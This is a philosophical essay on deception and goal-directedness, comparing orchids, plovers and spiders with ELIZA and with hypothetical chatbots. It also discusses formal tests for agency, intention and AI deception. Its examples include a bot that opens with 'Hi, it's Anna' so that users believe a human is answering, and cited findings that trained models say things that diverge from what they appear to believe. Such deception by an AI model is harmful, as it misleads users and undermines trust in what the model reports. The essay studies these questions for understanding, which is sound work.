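Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female bee or wasp. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen, and leaves it on the next flower that fools him. The orchid doesn't register whether a male has landed, and its flower would be the same if none ever did. Fooling males shaped the flower only across generations, because plants that attracted more of them left more offspring. The flower is deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's definition, since it exists because it misleads.

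The piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on the ground, has more control. When an intruder comes near its eggs or chicks, the plover may drag itself along the sand as if it had a broken wing, and a predator that follows it moves away from the nest. Many scientists thought this was a reflex, or a convulsion caused by conflicting urges to flee and to attack. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau tested these explanations on an island in Virginia by having people walk near nests and chicks.

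In 44 of 45 displays, someone who followed the bird to the end would have finished farther from its nest or young. In all 13 cases where a bird flew to a new position before displaying, it moved closer to the intruder, and usually towards the centre of the intruder's view. When the intruder didn't follow, the bird stopped and came back towards the person in 17 of 31 cases, and continued or intensified its display in another 9. When the intruder did follow, the bird never came back, though there were only five such cases. Ristau found it harder to establish that the birds were monitoring the intruder, because a plover's eyes are on the sides of its head and it can watch someone without turning. But photographs and videos show displaying birds looking back over their shoulders.

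These results are good evidence that the plover corrects its behaviour within a single encounter, and Ristau concluded that it wants to lead the intruder away. They are weaker evidence that it wants the intruder to *believe* anything. Ristau was puzzled that a bird whose display had failed would walk or fly back normally, which ought to spoil the pretence of injury. Bennett's method of choosing between goals, which he applied to the monkey and the leopard, supports attributing only the simpler goal of leading the intruder away.

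Portia, a genus of jumping spiders, can also work out which deceptive signal to use. Jackson and Wilcox (1993), in *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey*, describe how it invades another spider's web and makes vibrations that deceive the resident, which it then attacks and eats. *Arthropod Intelligence?* notes that the resident may eat Portia instead. Portia hunts many species, and it varies its vibrations until one gets the response it needs. *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* adds a fourth Portia species to the three already known to use this trial-and-error method.

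Portia is like program B, which kept whichever opening held people's attention longer, except that the spider can test its signals within one hunt. It tests whether the resident moves in the right way, and it can do this without any view about what the resident takes the vibrations to be. An animal can therefore deceive well, and even get better at it, while aiming only at what the deception brings.

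ELIZA is closest to the orchid, because neither responds to whether it has fooled anyone. But natural selection shaped the orchid's flower by favoring flowers that fooled pollinators, while a person wrote ELIZA's replies.

### What DOCTOR's replies are for

Suppose a user types "The funeral is tomorrow" and DOCTOR prints PLEASE GO ON. The program has found no keyword and has not interpreted the sentence, but the user may well think it has understood her. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, whether this reply deceives her depends on why it is in the script.

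Weizenbaum wrote that a principal aim of the script was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing misunderstandings. The remark does this largely by concealing that the program has not understood the user, who would have less reason to continue if she realised this. The concealment is therefore more than a side effect that Weizenbaum accepted. It is reasonable to say that the remark has the function of preventing her from learning something, and that it deceives her when it works, whether or not ELIZA has goals.

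Weizenbaum published DOCTOR as a program, however, and there is little sign that he chose its templates to make people believe a human was answering. A user who believed this anyway made a mistake that the replies encouraged, much as a monkey's mistaken alarm call misinforms its companions. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, the experimenters added delays to ELIZA's messages, and these did have the function of misleading the interrogators about who was answering. To the extent that the delays led interrogators to choose ELIZA as the human, they deceived those interrogators.

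Whether DOCTOR's replies deceived users depends on what Weizenbaum meant them to do. He told the historian Pamela McCorduck, in an interview that Shrager quotes, that people at parties often give a suitable reply to something they haven't fully understood, and that this is "not cheating". If he had written DOCTOR only to demonstrate pattern matching, without meaning to hide anything, its replies would have misled users without deceiving them. If he wanted to study misunderstanding, as Shrager believes, some of the replies may have had the function of causing it, since otherwise he would have had nothing to study.

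When we call ELIZA's replies deceptive in this sense, we are describing how they came to be there, so the same program could be deceptive or not depending on its author's purpose. Similarly, a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is indistinguishable from a genuine one.

Replies can also acquire a function later, if people copy a program because of what its replies do. ELIZA may be the most copied program in history, but the evidence Shrager collected suggests that it spread for more ordinary reasons than its ability to mislead people. Bernie Cosell, who wrote the Lisp version, recalled that he wanted to learn Lisp and thought Weizenbaum's article was "way cool". In 1977, the year the Apple II and two other popular home computers appeared, the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a BASIC version only a couple of pages long. Hobbyists typed it in, and hundreds of further versions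 followed.

People who typed in DOCTOR line by line would have known that no person was answering, but they may have copied it because it fooled others, just as magicians copy tricks that fool audiences. Shrager gives this idea some support by saying that DOCTOR became the only script anyone saw because it was so good for such a simple program. But it was also the script that Weizenbaum had published. To show that DOCTOR spread because it misled people, we would need to compare it with a script that was just as short and easy to obtain but misled fewer people.

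Program B is a clearer case. Suppose opening Y says "Hi, it's Anna", and people stay longer because they believe it, as the operator of a commercial bot might hope. B will come to choose Y more often because Y misleads them. Misleading users is then Y's function, but it is still not one of B's goals.

### Confiding in a program

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few lines to DOCTOR. She had watched him work on the program for months, so she can't have thought that a person was answering.

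She may have had some other false belief, such as that the program understood her. DOCTOR's replies could have encouraged that belief, and if so, they may have deceived her. She may also have assumed that nobody else could read what she typed, but nothing in the script encourages this. Or she may have had no false beliefs at all. A novel can make people cry without deceiving them, because they know its characters are invented.

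One way to find out would be to ask whether she expected DOCTOR to remember her troubles the next day, or to notice if she contradicted herself. If she expected nothing that the program couldn't do, it didn't deceive her, however much she told it. But we can't assume this about every user who knows they're talking to a chatbot. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite Marchegiani's argument that people can know this and still hold false beliefs about the chatbot, which lead them to apply social norms where they don't belong.

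### Whether this makes deception too common

The functional definition of deception doesn't require intention, but it doesn't count every misleading appearance as deception. A straight stick looks bent in water and a mirage looks like a lake, but the definition excludes both because the stick and the hot air don't exist in order to mislead.

Signals between cooperating animals are a harder case. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional theories, and Skyrms's in particular, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. An example invented by Artiga and Paternotte illustrates the problem. A mutation makes some monkeys much better at detecting an elusive predator, and they warn their group with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that isn't ideal but is better than anything else they could do. Artiga and Paternotte call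 this altruistic deception. It seems more natural to say that the monkeys use one call for two predators.

I don't think this defeats the functional definition, because we can apply it more strictly than they do. The call persists because it makes relatives flee, and it would work just as well if they learned to take it as a warning of either predator, so misinforming them isn't its function. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later defence of the functional theory, makes a broader change, relying on an account of mimicry and giving less weight to deceptive signals.

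A definition of deception can also be too narrow. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once this mimicry is well established, a flash indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, but it doesn't change the odds of one versus the other. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the flash was therefore no longer misleading, so it wasn't deceptive. By the same reasoning, a chatbot posing as a human wouldn't be deceptive on a website where customers already know that half of the agents are programs. Fallis and Lewis later changed their approach. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

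An artefact's function usually comes from its designer's intention. Applying the functional definition to a program therefore still usually requires an intention to mislead, but the intention is the designer's, not the program's.

Babel and colleagues would remove even this requirement. They argue that a designer who gives a machine humanlike features is engaging in a form of deception, intentionally or not, when the machine claims humanlikeness, agency or selfhood. They distinguish four levels, starting at level 0, where the machine claims no human qualities. At level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2 it implies that it has aims of its own, for instance by saying "I", and at level 3 it claims to have feelings or a lasting self. Most of DOCTOR's replies would fall at level 2, but I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY belongs at level 3.

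The levels are useful for describing what a program's words suggest to people. But Babel and colleagues also define deception as a deliberate act, which is hard to reconcile with calling unintentional design deceptive. The functional definition avoids this problem. If a designer gives a robot a face purely for decoration, the face isn't deceptive, even if some people trust the robot too much because of it. The face becomes deceptive if the company notices this effect and keeps the face for that reason.

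### Indifference to truth

A speaker can also mislead people without caring whether what he says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. *On Bullshit* contrasts the bullshitter with the liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to lead others away from it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the greatness of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants people to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he doesn't care whether his claims are true.

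Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They thought it misleading to call a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model tries to perceive the world and fails. They distinguished *soft* bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for the truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argued that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, but were more tentative about calling it hard bullshit, since that depends on whether the model's function of imitating human speech counts as an intention.

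ELIZA produces little bullshit of either kind, because most of its replies are questions and requests, which are neither true nor false. Expressions of sympathy are an exception, and so is I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. That statement is accurate, but the program would print it even if it were false.

Frankfurt's orator is indifferent to truth because he has a different goal. A program without goals cannot be indifferent in this way, but it can be indifferent in the weaker sense that the truth makes no difference to what it does. A broken thermostat is indifferent to the temperature in this weaker sense, though it has no other goal. Soft bullshit seems to require only the weaker indifference, while hard bullshit requires a goal.

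Sarah Fisher's *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (2024) takes a view that fits the weaker sense. She argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether its answer is true, and that models with suitable safeguards need not bullshit. Her condition concerns what happens before the model answers, so we can apply it without deciding whether the model wants anything.

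*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, measured indifference to truth by comparing what a model appeared to believe, judging by the probabilities it gave to different answers, with what it told the user. The two were less closely related after developers had trained the model on people's ratings of its replies. Such a model has information about the truth, but that information doesn't determine what it says. This makes it much closer to the orator than ELIZA is, because ELIZA has no information about the truth to disregard.

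## Formal tests for goals, applied to a simple chatbot

Definitions in words leave room for argument about ELIZA. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, under which even a weak kind of agent acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. When DOCTOR brings up the boyfriend again, one reader could say that it is taking the initiative, and another that a counter has merely reached the right value.

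Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have proposed definitions of goals that are exact enough for an experiment or a calculation to replace some of this argument. They meant the definitions for trained AI systems, but programs A, B and C are small enough to work through by hand. A is ELIZA with opening X written into its script, B keeps switching to whichever opening keeps users talking past ten turns, and C is a copy of B that someone locked to X.

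### Changing what the replies do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

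To apply the definition, we draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph for our programs needs only two variables, the opening and how long the user stays, with an arrow from the first to the second. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for the opening is the program's way of choosing between X and Y. The mechanism for the length of stay is the users' taste. At first, 60% of users stay past ten turns after X and 40% after Y. The program is an agent if there is also an arrow from the users' taste to the program's way of choosing. To test for this arrow, we reverse the users' taste, leave everything else alone, and see whether the program chooses differently.

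Only B is an agent by this definition, because it moves to Y while A and C go on using X. The change has to last, because B would not react to a reversal that affected a single conversation. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by making the change in every round and looking at the behaviour once any learning has settled. They also prove that their procedure finds the right graph, but the proof assumes agents that always choose the best policy and never switch between equally good ones. B tries the worse opening in a tenth of its conversations, so it fits the definition, but the proof does not quite cover it.

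The procedure can also separate an agent's ends from its means. Suppose again that opening Y says "Hi, it's Anna" and that people stay longer because they believe it. We add the user's belief to the graph, between the opening and the length of stay, and then break the link between believing and staying. B no longer chooses openings by whether people believe them, so their belief was only a means to longer conversations. But we can repeat the test after adding the length that B writes in its records. If we break the link between actual and recorded length, B chooses openings by the recorded length, so long conversations were also a means. Kenton and colleagues accept that if a graph leaves out the real objective, their procedure labels whatever feeds into it as the objective.

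This test is harder to pass than the feedback test. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent, and neither is a trained network whose weights no longer change. ELIZA's search for a matching pattern also fails, because the program searches the same way whatever a match leads to.

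The verdict changes if we count whatever made the system as part of it. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. C and its tuning process are also an agent, because tuning on users with the opposite taste would have produced a program that uses Y. A is an agent only together with Weizenbaum, who wanted the script to keep people talking and would presumably have written a different opening if he had known that it worked better.

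Kenton and colleagues think the wider boundary is the relevant one for many purposes, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That seems right for predicting what a system is likely to do to people. But including Weizenbaum replaces the question of whether the program itself has a goal with a different question.

The boundary is also easy to draw in the wrong place. *Discovering Agents* re-examines a content recommender design that Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, had earlier judged safe with other colleagues. The recommender aimed for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the user's actual clicks, so it seemed to have no incentive to influence anyone's opinions. But if engineers build the model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and then the recommendations.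 Similarly, a chatbot whose owner retunes it every month on new conversations would look like C on any given day and like B over a year.

### A device or a goal-seeker

No experiment is necessary for the test in *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg, only a record of what the system did. They compare two families of descriptions. A "device" description says which output follows which input. An "agent" description names a goal and says that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

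P(agent given the behaviour) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)

Each M is the average probability that the descriptions in a family assign to the observed behaviour. In the most general version, each extra bit needed to write a description halves its weight in that average, so simplicity matters as well as fit.

"Agents and Devices" applies this test to a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent family predicted its path about 900 times better than the device family. When it ran in circles, the device family did more than 100 million times better. When it turned at every wall it met, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" described it much better than a desire to avoid walls. DOCTOR responds to keywords in much the same way.

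The openings example is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the only device uses X with some fixed probability, and the only goal is to keep users past ten turns, pursued with some fixed error rate. Suppose too that the goal-seeker knows which opening currently works. Following the paper, we weight all probabilities equally, and all error rates equally. As long as X is the better opening, "uses X" and "uses the best opening" describe the same choices, so both families give any record the same probability, and all three programs come out at exactly 50%.

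Now suppose that users' taste reverses after 100 conversations and we watch another 150. A still uses X every time. The device description predicts this, while the goal description is wrong all 150 times. The odds are more than 10<sup>71</sup> to one that A is a device, and they are the same for C. B takes about 50 conversations to adjust and then uses Y nine times out of ten. If its results follow the averages, the odds are about 400 billion to one that B is an agent.

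The tie before the reversal illustrates two objections that Kenton and colleagues raise. When a system has very few possible actions, a clever description of its behavior can't be any shorter than a plain one. And a test that considers only what a system did can't distinguish a system that is pursuing a goal from one that already happens to be doing the right thing.

The odds for B also overstate the case for a goal, because I compared the goal with a very crude device. The rule "Use the opening with the better recent record, except one time in ten" also maps inputs to outputs, and it predicts even the 50 conversations in which B is still catching up. A goal description could match it by adding an account of how B learns which opening works, but would then be no shorter. B is therefore close to the thermostat, which Orseau, McGill and Legg put "on the knife edge" because both ways of describing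 it are equally simple. If we allow every device that a computer could simulate, a goal description can never beat the best device description by more than a fixed margin, because one of those devices is a program that takes any goal and computes how to pursue it.

### A score in bits

A more recent proposal replaces the verdict with a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They take a supposed goal and construct a range of policies, from hopeless to perfect, each of which is as random as it can be while achieving a given level of success. They pick the one that best predicts the system, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random:

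MEG = max over π* of the average, under the system's own policy, of Σ [log π*(choice given what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", π* is a policy from that range, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over the system's choices.

Suppose DOCTOR has only two replies, an expression of sympathy and PLEASE GO ON, and that its supposed goal is for users to feel heard. Sympathy suits unhappy users and PLEASE GO ON suits the rest. If the script's list of sad words leads it to the suitable reply 75% of the time, the best-predicting π* also picks the suitable reply 75% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

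0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.439 − 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

A perfect match would score 1 bit and a coin toss would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 0.69. Their example of a mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, but on their scale, which is 0.28 bits.

DOCTOR therefore scores 0.19 bits for wanting users to feel heard, although nothing in it registers how anyone feels. Over 100 independent replies the score would reach 19 bits, or odds of about 480,000 to one against DOCTOR choosing its replies at random. But nobody believed it chose them at random, and the score is not evidence against the rival explanation, that DOCTOR follows a list of sad words.

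The table shows the two openings' scores for the goal of keeping users past ten turns, in bits per conversation. The scores leave out the time B takes to catch up.

| Program | While users prefer X | While users prefer Y | Over equal periods of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ELIZA) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (keeps adjusting) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C (frozen) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

While tastes are stable, B again scores lowest because it keeps testing the worse opening. A gets the maximum score even when it always uses the worse opening, because MacDermott and colleagues treat consistent failure as no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that such scores could be made negative, which would change A's second score to −1 but leave its first at 1.

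Only the last column ranks the programs sensibly, and we could fill it in only by changing what users like. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. They suggest that scoring a system under deliberately altered conditions, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

The score handles some trivial goals well. In a small grid world with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal but 16.8 when three did, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, DOCTOR scores zero for the goal of printing a reply of any kind, because every option achieves it. But it gets the maximum score for the goal of printing exactly what it prints, as any program without randomness would. MacDermott and colleagues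 warn for this reason that we would learn little from scoring a language model against its own text.

### Intention and deception in causal models

Having a goal is weaker than having an intention, which a related group of researchers defines separately in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. She would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have stayed at home if the money had been certain, but he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway. So he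 intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In symbols, an agent following policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y turns out as it would have under π

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps out side effects. If Alice gives to charity and gets a newsletter she doesn't want, guaranteeing her the newsletter contributes nothing to making the alternative as good.

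We can rarely inspect an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4, a language model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

We need that comparison with "apple" when we test ELIZA. Suppose we want to know whether DOCTOR intends the user to think it is human. We guarantee that outcome by having her type "You are human", and the reply changes to WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM HUMAN. But typing "You are a dentist" changes the reply in exactly the same way, so the change doesn't show that DOCTOR had been trying to make her believe it was human and adapted once she did.

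Suppose we guarantee that every user stays past ten turns, whichever opening the program uses. A and C still use X, so by this test neither intended users to stay. B did intend them to stay, because it no longer has any reason to favour one opening, and its next choice depends on how it breaks ties. Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural version of the test may attribute intentions to anything that adapts, and say that it suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent.

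The case of "Hi, it's Anna" is more difficult. If users would believe they were talking to Anna whichever opening B used, B would have no reason to prefer Y. B therefore seems to intend the false belief, since Ward and colleagues count the means to an intended end as intended. I think this is wrong about B, and their own example shows why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis intended to kill his uncle but not the pedestrian, because he did not know they were the same man. Intentions depend on the agent's own picture of what causes what, and the behavioural test works only if the tester's graph matches that picture. Our graph includes the user's belief, but B keeps only counts of how long people stayed, so at most it intends them to stay.

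Ward and three of the same colleagues had earlier worked out a causal definition of deception, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. One agent deceives another about some claim if it meets three conditions:

1. It intentionally causes the other's decision.
2. The other falsely believes the claim.
3. It does not believe the claim itself.

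In this sense, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

Their example is a war game in which an army is usually strong but sometimes weak. A weak army would rather retreat, but it defends its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and not attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat, so it intends to prevent the attack. The enemy acts as it would if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The weak army has therefore deceived the enemy.

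A user who thinks a person is answering her can satisfy the second condition, because she might stop confiding if she found out it was a program. ELIZA trivially satisfies the third, since it has no beliefs about who is answering. It fails the first because nothing in its script would change if the user were certain to keep typing, which means it does not intentionally cause her to do so. C fails in the same way.

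B, however, meets all three conditions when it uses "Hi, it's Anna", if we accept that it intends users to stay. It meets them even though it has no information about what anyone believes, because the first condition requires only an intention to affect what the other party *does*. This makes the definition too broad. If a user stays because of B's opening and also wrongly assumes that the service is free, B meets the conditions for deceiving her about the price, although nothing B did led to that mistake. Requiring an intention to cause the belief itself would exclude both cases, though B's opening could still be deceptive in the functional sense.

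### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize the score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, and they use the same mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. This seems wrong as a criticism of the score, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that grid, but the agent still scores zero.

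The example is better evidence of the opposite problem, that a system with a goal can score zero. A hungry mouse searching for cheese that isn't there also scores zero. So does program B if we give it a recording of an old conversation in place of a live user, because nothing B prints can affect how long the recording lasts. ELIZA would score zero for the same reason. The method in *Agents and Devices* is no better here, since every action is equally good for the goal, and assuming the goal doesn't help us predict which action will be taken. *Discovering Agents* lets the tester change the world. If we put the cheese back, or replace the recording with people, the mouse and B will adapt, but ELIZA will not.

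Their next example replaces the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so whatever it does is the best it can do. None of the methods classifies the stone as an agent. Its score is zero because it has only one option, and it doesn't adapt to anything. On the approach of *Agents and Devices*, the stone's behaviour is no evidence either way, because it can do only one thing. The probability that it is an agent therefore stays at 50%, which is odd for a stone but reflects the choice of even odds at the start.

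Granularity is a much more serious problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Whatever goal we name, we can always add another detail and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Experiments can rule out some candidates. For example, we could pay users to keep typing nonsense to see whether B aims for long conversations or enjoyable ones. But we can only test distinctions that we have thought of and put in the graph, and there are always more. So I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no complete and uniquely correct statement of B's goal.

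The result also depends on how the graph is labelled. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the mouse example if some variables are labelled as mechanisms, but finds none if the same causal structure is drawn without those labels. In *Agents and Devices*, as with B, the answer depends on which devices we allow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only "the relation between a system and the modeling framework used to observe it".

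Some verdicts are still less arbitrary than others. If we test the program without its author, ELIZA's script stays the same whatever effect its replies have on people, so it fails whether the supposed goal is that users stay, feel heard, or believe they are talking to a person called Anna. Granularity makes it hard to say which goal an adaptable system has, but a system that doesn't adapt to any of the candidates fails however finely we divide them.

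Users also complicate the measurements. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, each having to guess what the other will do, and show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A suspicious user and a program like B would pose a similar problem, since each would be adjusting to the other. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the causal approach from individuals to groups. It keeps the idea that calling something goal-directed requires considering what it would have done in other circumstances. The clinic manager who rewrites ELIZA's opening every Friday would be a natural test case.

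Other recent work looks for goals inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we end up defining agency as behaviour and can no longer tell an agent from a good imitation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests both what a model does and what it represents, because a capable system can behave well while pursuing a different goal.

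Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a goal can't be recognised from the arrangement. The experiment only weakly supports this general claim, because it used raw weights, very simple networks and two artificial tasks. ELIZA doesn't pose this difficulty, because we can read its code.

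## Whether an agent needs a model of itself

Program B changes its opening when users' tastes change, but it contains no description of itself. It has two sets of results and a rule for comparing them. Some philosophers would say B is not an agent, because it adjusts its behaviour without representing that behaviour as its own.

### What a self-model can be

A self-model is a representation, within a system, of that system's own body, states, abilities or actions, which the system uses. This covers at least four different abilities:

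- **Telling changes it caused from other changes.** When you turn your eyes, the scene doesn't seem to move, because your brain allows for the movement. If you push gently on the side of your eye with a finger, the scene jumps.
- **Representing its own body or abilities**, as a climber does when she judges that a hold is out of reach.
- **Representing itself as a cause within its plans**, as in "if I leave now, I'll catch the train".
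- **Representing its own goals and reasons**, as someone does who knows that he took a job for the money.

ELIZA often prints "I", but it doesn't use the word to represent itself. Either Weizenbaum typed the word into a template, or the pronoun swap made it from a "you" in the user's sentence. If he had typed NAPOLEON instead, the program would print WHY DO YOU THINK NAPOLEON HATE YOU and otherwise run as before. The DOCTOR template WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME seems to distinguish the program from the user. But a user who types "You is a pronoun" can get that reply too, because the swap turns the sentence into "I is a pronoun" and the pattern requires only an "I".

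ELIZA also keeps no copy of its replies, so if the user types one back, the program processes it like any other input. The nearest thing it has to a self-model is its record of the template it last used for each pattern, because this describes the program's own actions and guides the next one. But the record isn't linked to the word "I", and it contains nothing about what those actions achieved, why the program took them, or what else it could do.

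### The argument for requiring one

The argument that agency requires a self-model has three premises:

1. An agent directs its own behaviour. It doesn't merely contain processes that push it towards a result.
2. To direct its behaviour, a system must represent that behaviour as its own, and the representation must help to bring the behaviour about.
3. A representation of this sort is a self-model.
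4. So every agent has a self-model.

The third premise is true by definition, so the dispute is about the other two. David Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, defends both by comparing two catches. In the first, a child accidentally brushes a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realise that it is falling. In the second, an older child picks up the glass and calls "Here, catch!", and you catch it on purpose. Both movements are directed at saving the glass, and hand-eye coordination corrects both along the way. Yet Velleman counts only the second as a full action, because in the first you had no chance to take control. He likens the difference to that between managed and unmanaged work.

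On his account, you take control by accepting that you will put out your hand to save the glass, and you then put it out partly because you accepted this. He calls this directive knowledge, since the thought comes true by helping to cause the action it describes. The thought has this effect because people are inclined to be in conscious control of what they do. That inclination holds you back until you have settled what you will do, and then adds to the motive you already had.

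This defends the second premise well for deliberate human action, but Velleman doesn't extend it to everything with a goal. He says he is describing agency at its fullest, and he leaves open how far behaviour can fall short of that and still count as action. The reflexive catch also has a goal, and he writes that "Simply being goal directed is not a mark of action." So a system could have goals without any of the self-knowledge he describes.

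Velleman starts by asking how to find an agent among the workings of the mind. *Agency and Alienation* rejects that starting point and argues that we should look at the agent's place in the world she inhabits. If that is right, adding another inner state, even one about oneself, is the wrong way to turn behaviour into action.

Harry Frankfurt thought that being a person requires an attitude to one's own desires. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* gives the example of two drug addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but the craving is too strong. The other doesn't care whether he is an addict. Frankfurt called the indifferent addict a wanton, and he thought that animals and children were wantons too. But a wanton still wants things and can reason about how to get them. Frankfurt's requirement separates persons from other creatures with desires, so it can't show that having a goal takes a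 self-model. ELIZA has no desires, so it is neither a person nor a wanton in Frankfurt's sense.

John Perry's argument seems to apply to much simpler agents. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. Perry believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with his own sack only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". No description of the shopper could have replaced the "I", because Perry might not have realised that the description fitted him. This suggests that beliefs lead to action only when the believer would express them using "I".

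Even so, a system need not represent the "I" separately. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) compares a person's image of himself to a photograph with "This is me" written on the back. He contrasts this with seeing, which shows things from the viewer's position without showing the viewer. Similarly, the agent of a plan may appear nowhere in it. Perry later made a similar point about people who discuss only their local weather and so never need to name the place. A thermostat needs no symbol for "this room", since no other room's temperature reaches it. Perry did need the thought "I" in the supermarket, because several shoppers might have been making the mess.

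The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues derive a self-model from active inference, a mathematical theory. In *The Anatomy of Choice* (2013), they describe a system that models the causes of its sensations, including its own actions. The system predicts what each available course of action would lead to, assigns a higher probability to those that would bring about the outcomes it prefers, and acts on those probabilities. In effect, it works out what it will do by assuming that it will act to get what it prefers, which resembles Velleman's directive knowledge.

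A system built this way represents itself as a cause, but the same mathematics can also describe systems that contain no such model. We could say that a thermostat expects 20 degrees and infers that it is about to turn on the heating, although it contains only a sensor and a switch. Friston's *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) argues that only systems that infer the consequences of their possible future actions have minds. That excludes the thermostat, but it also makes the theory an account of agents that plan, and leaves open whether everything with a goal must plan.

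### Goals without a self-model

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It compares the concentration of a nutrient now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often while the level is rising, which on average takes it towards food. The comparison depends on the bacterium's own movement, but the cell contains no representation of itself. On the feedback account, both the bacterium and the thermostat can have goals without a self-model.

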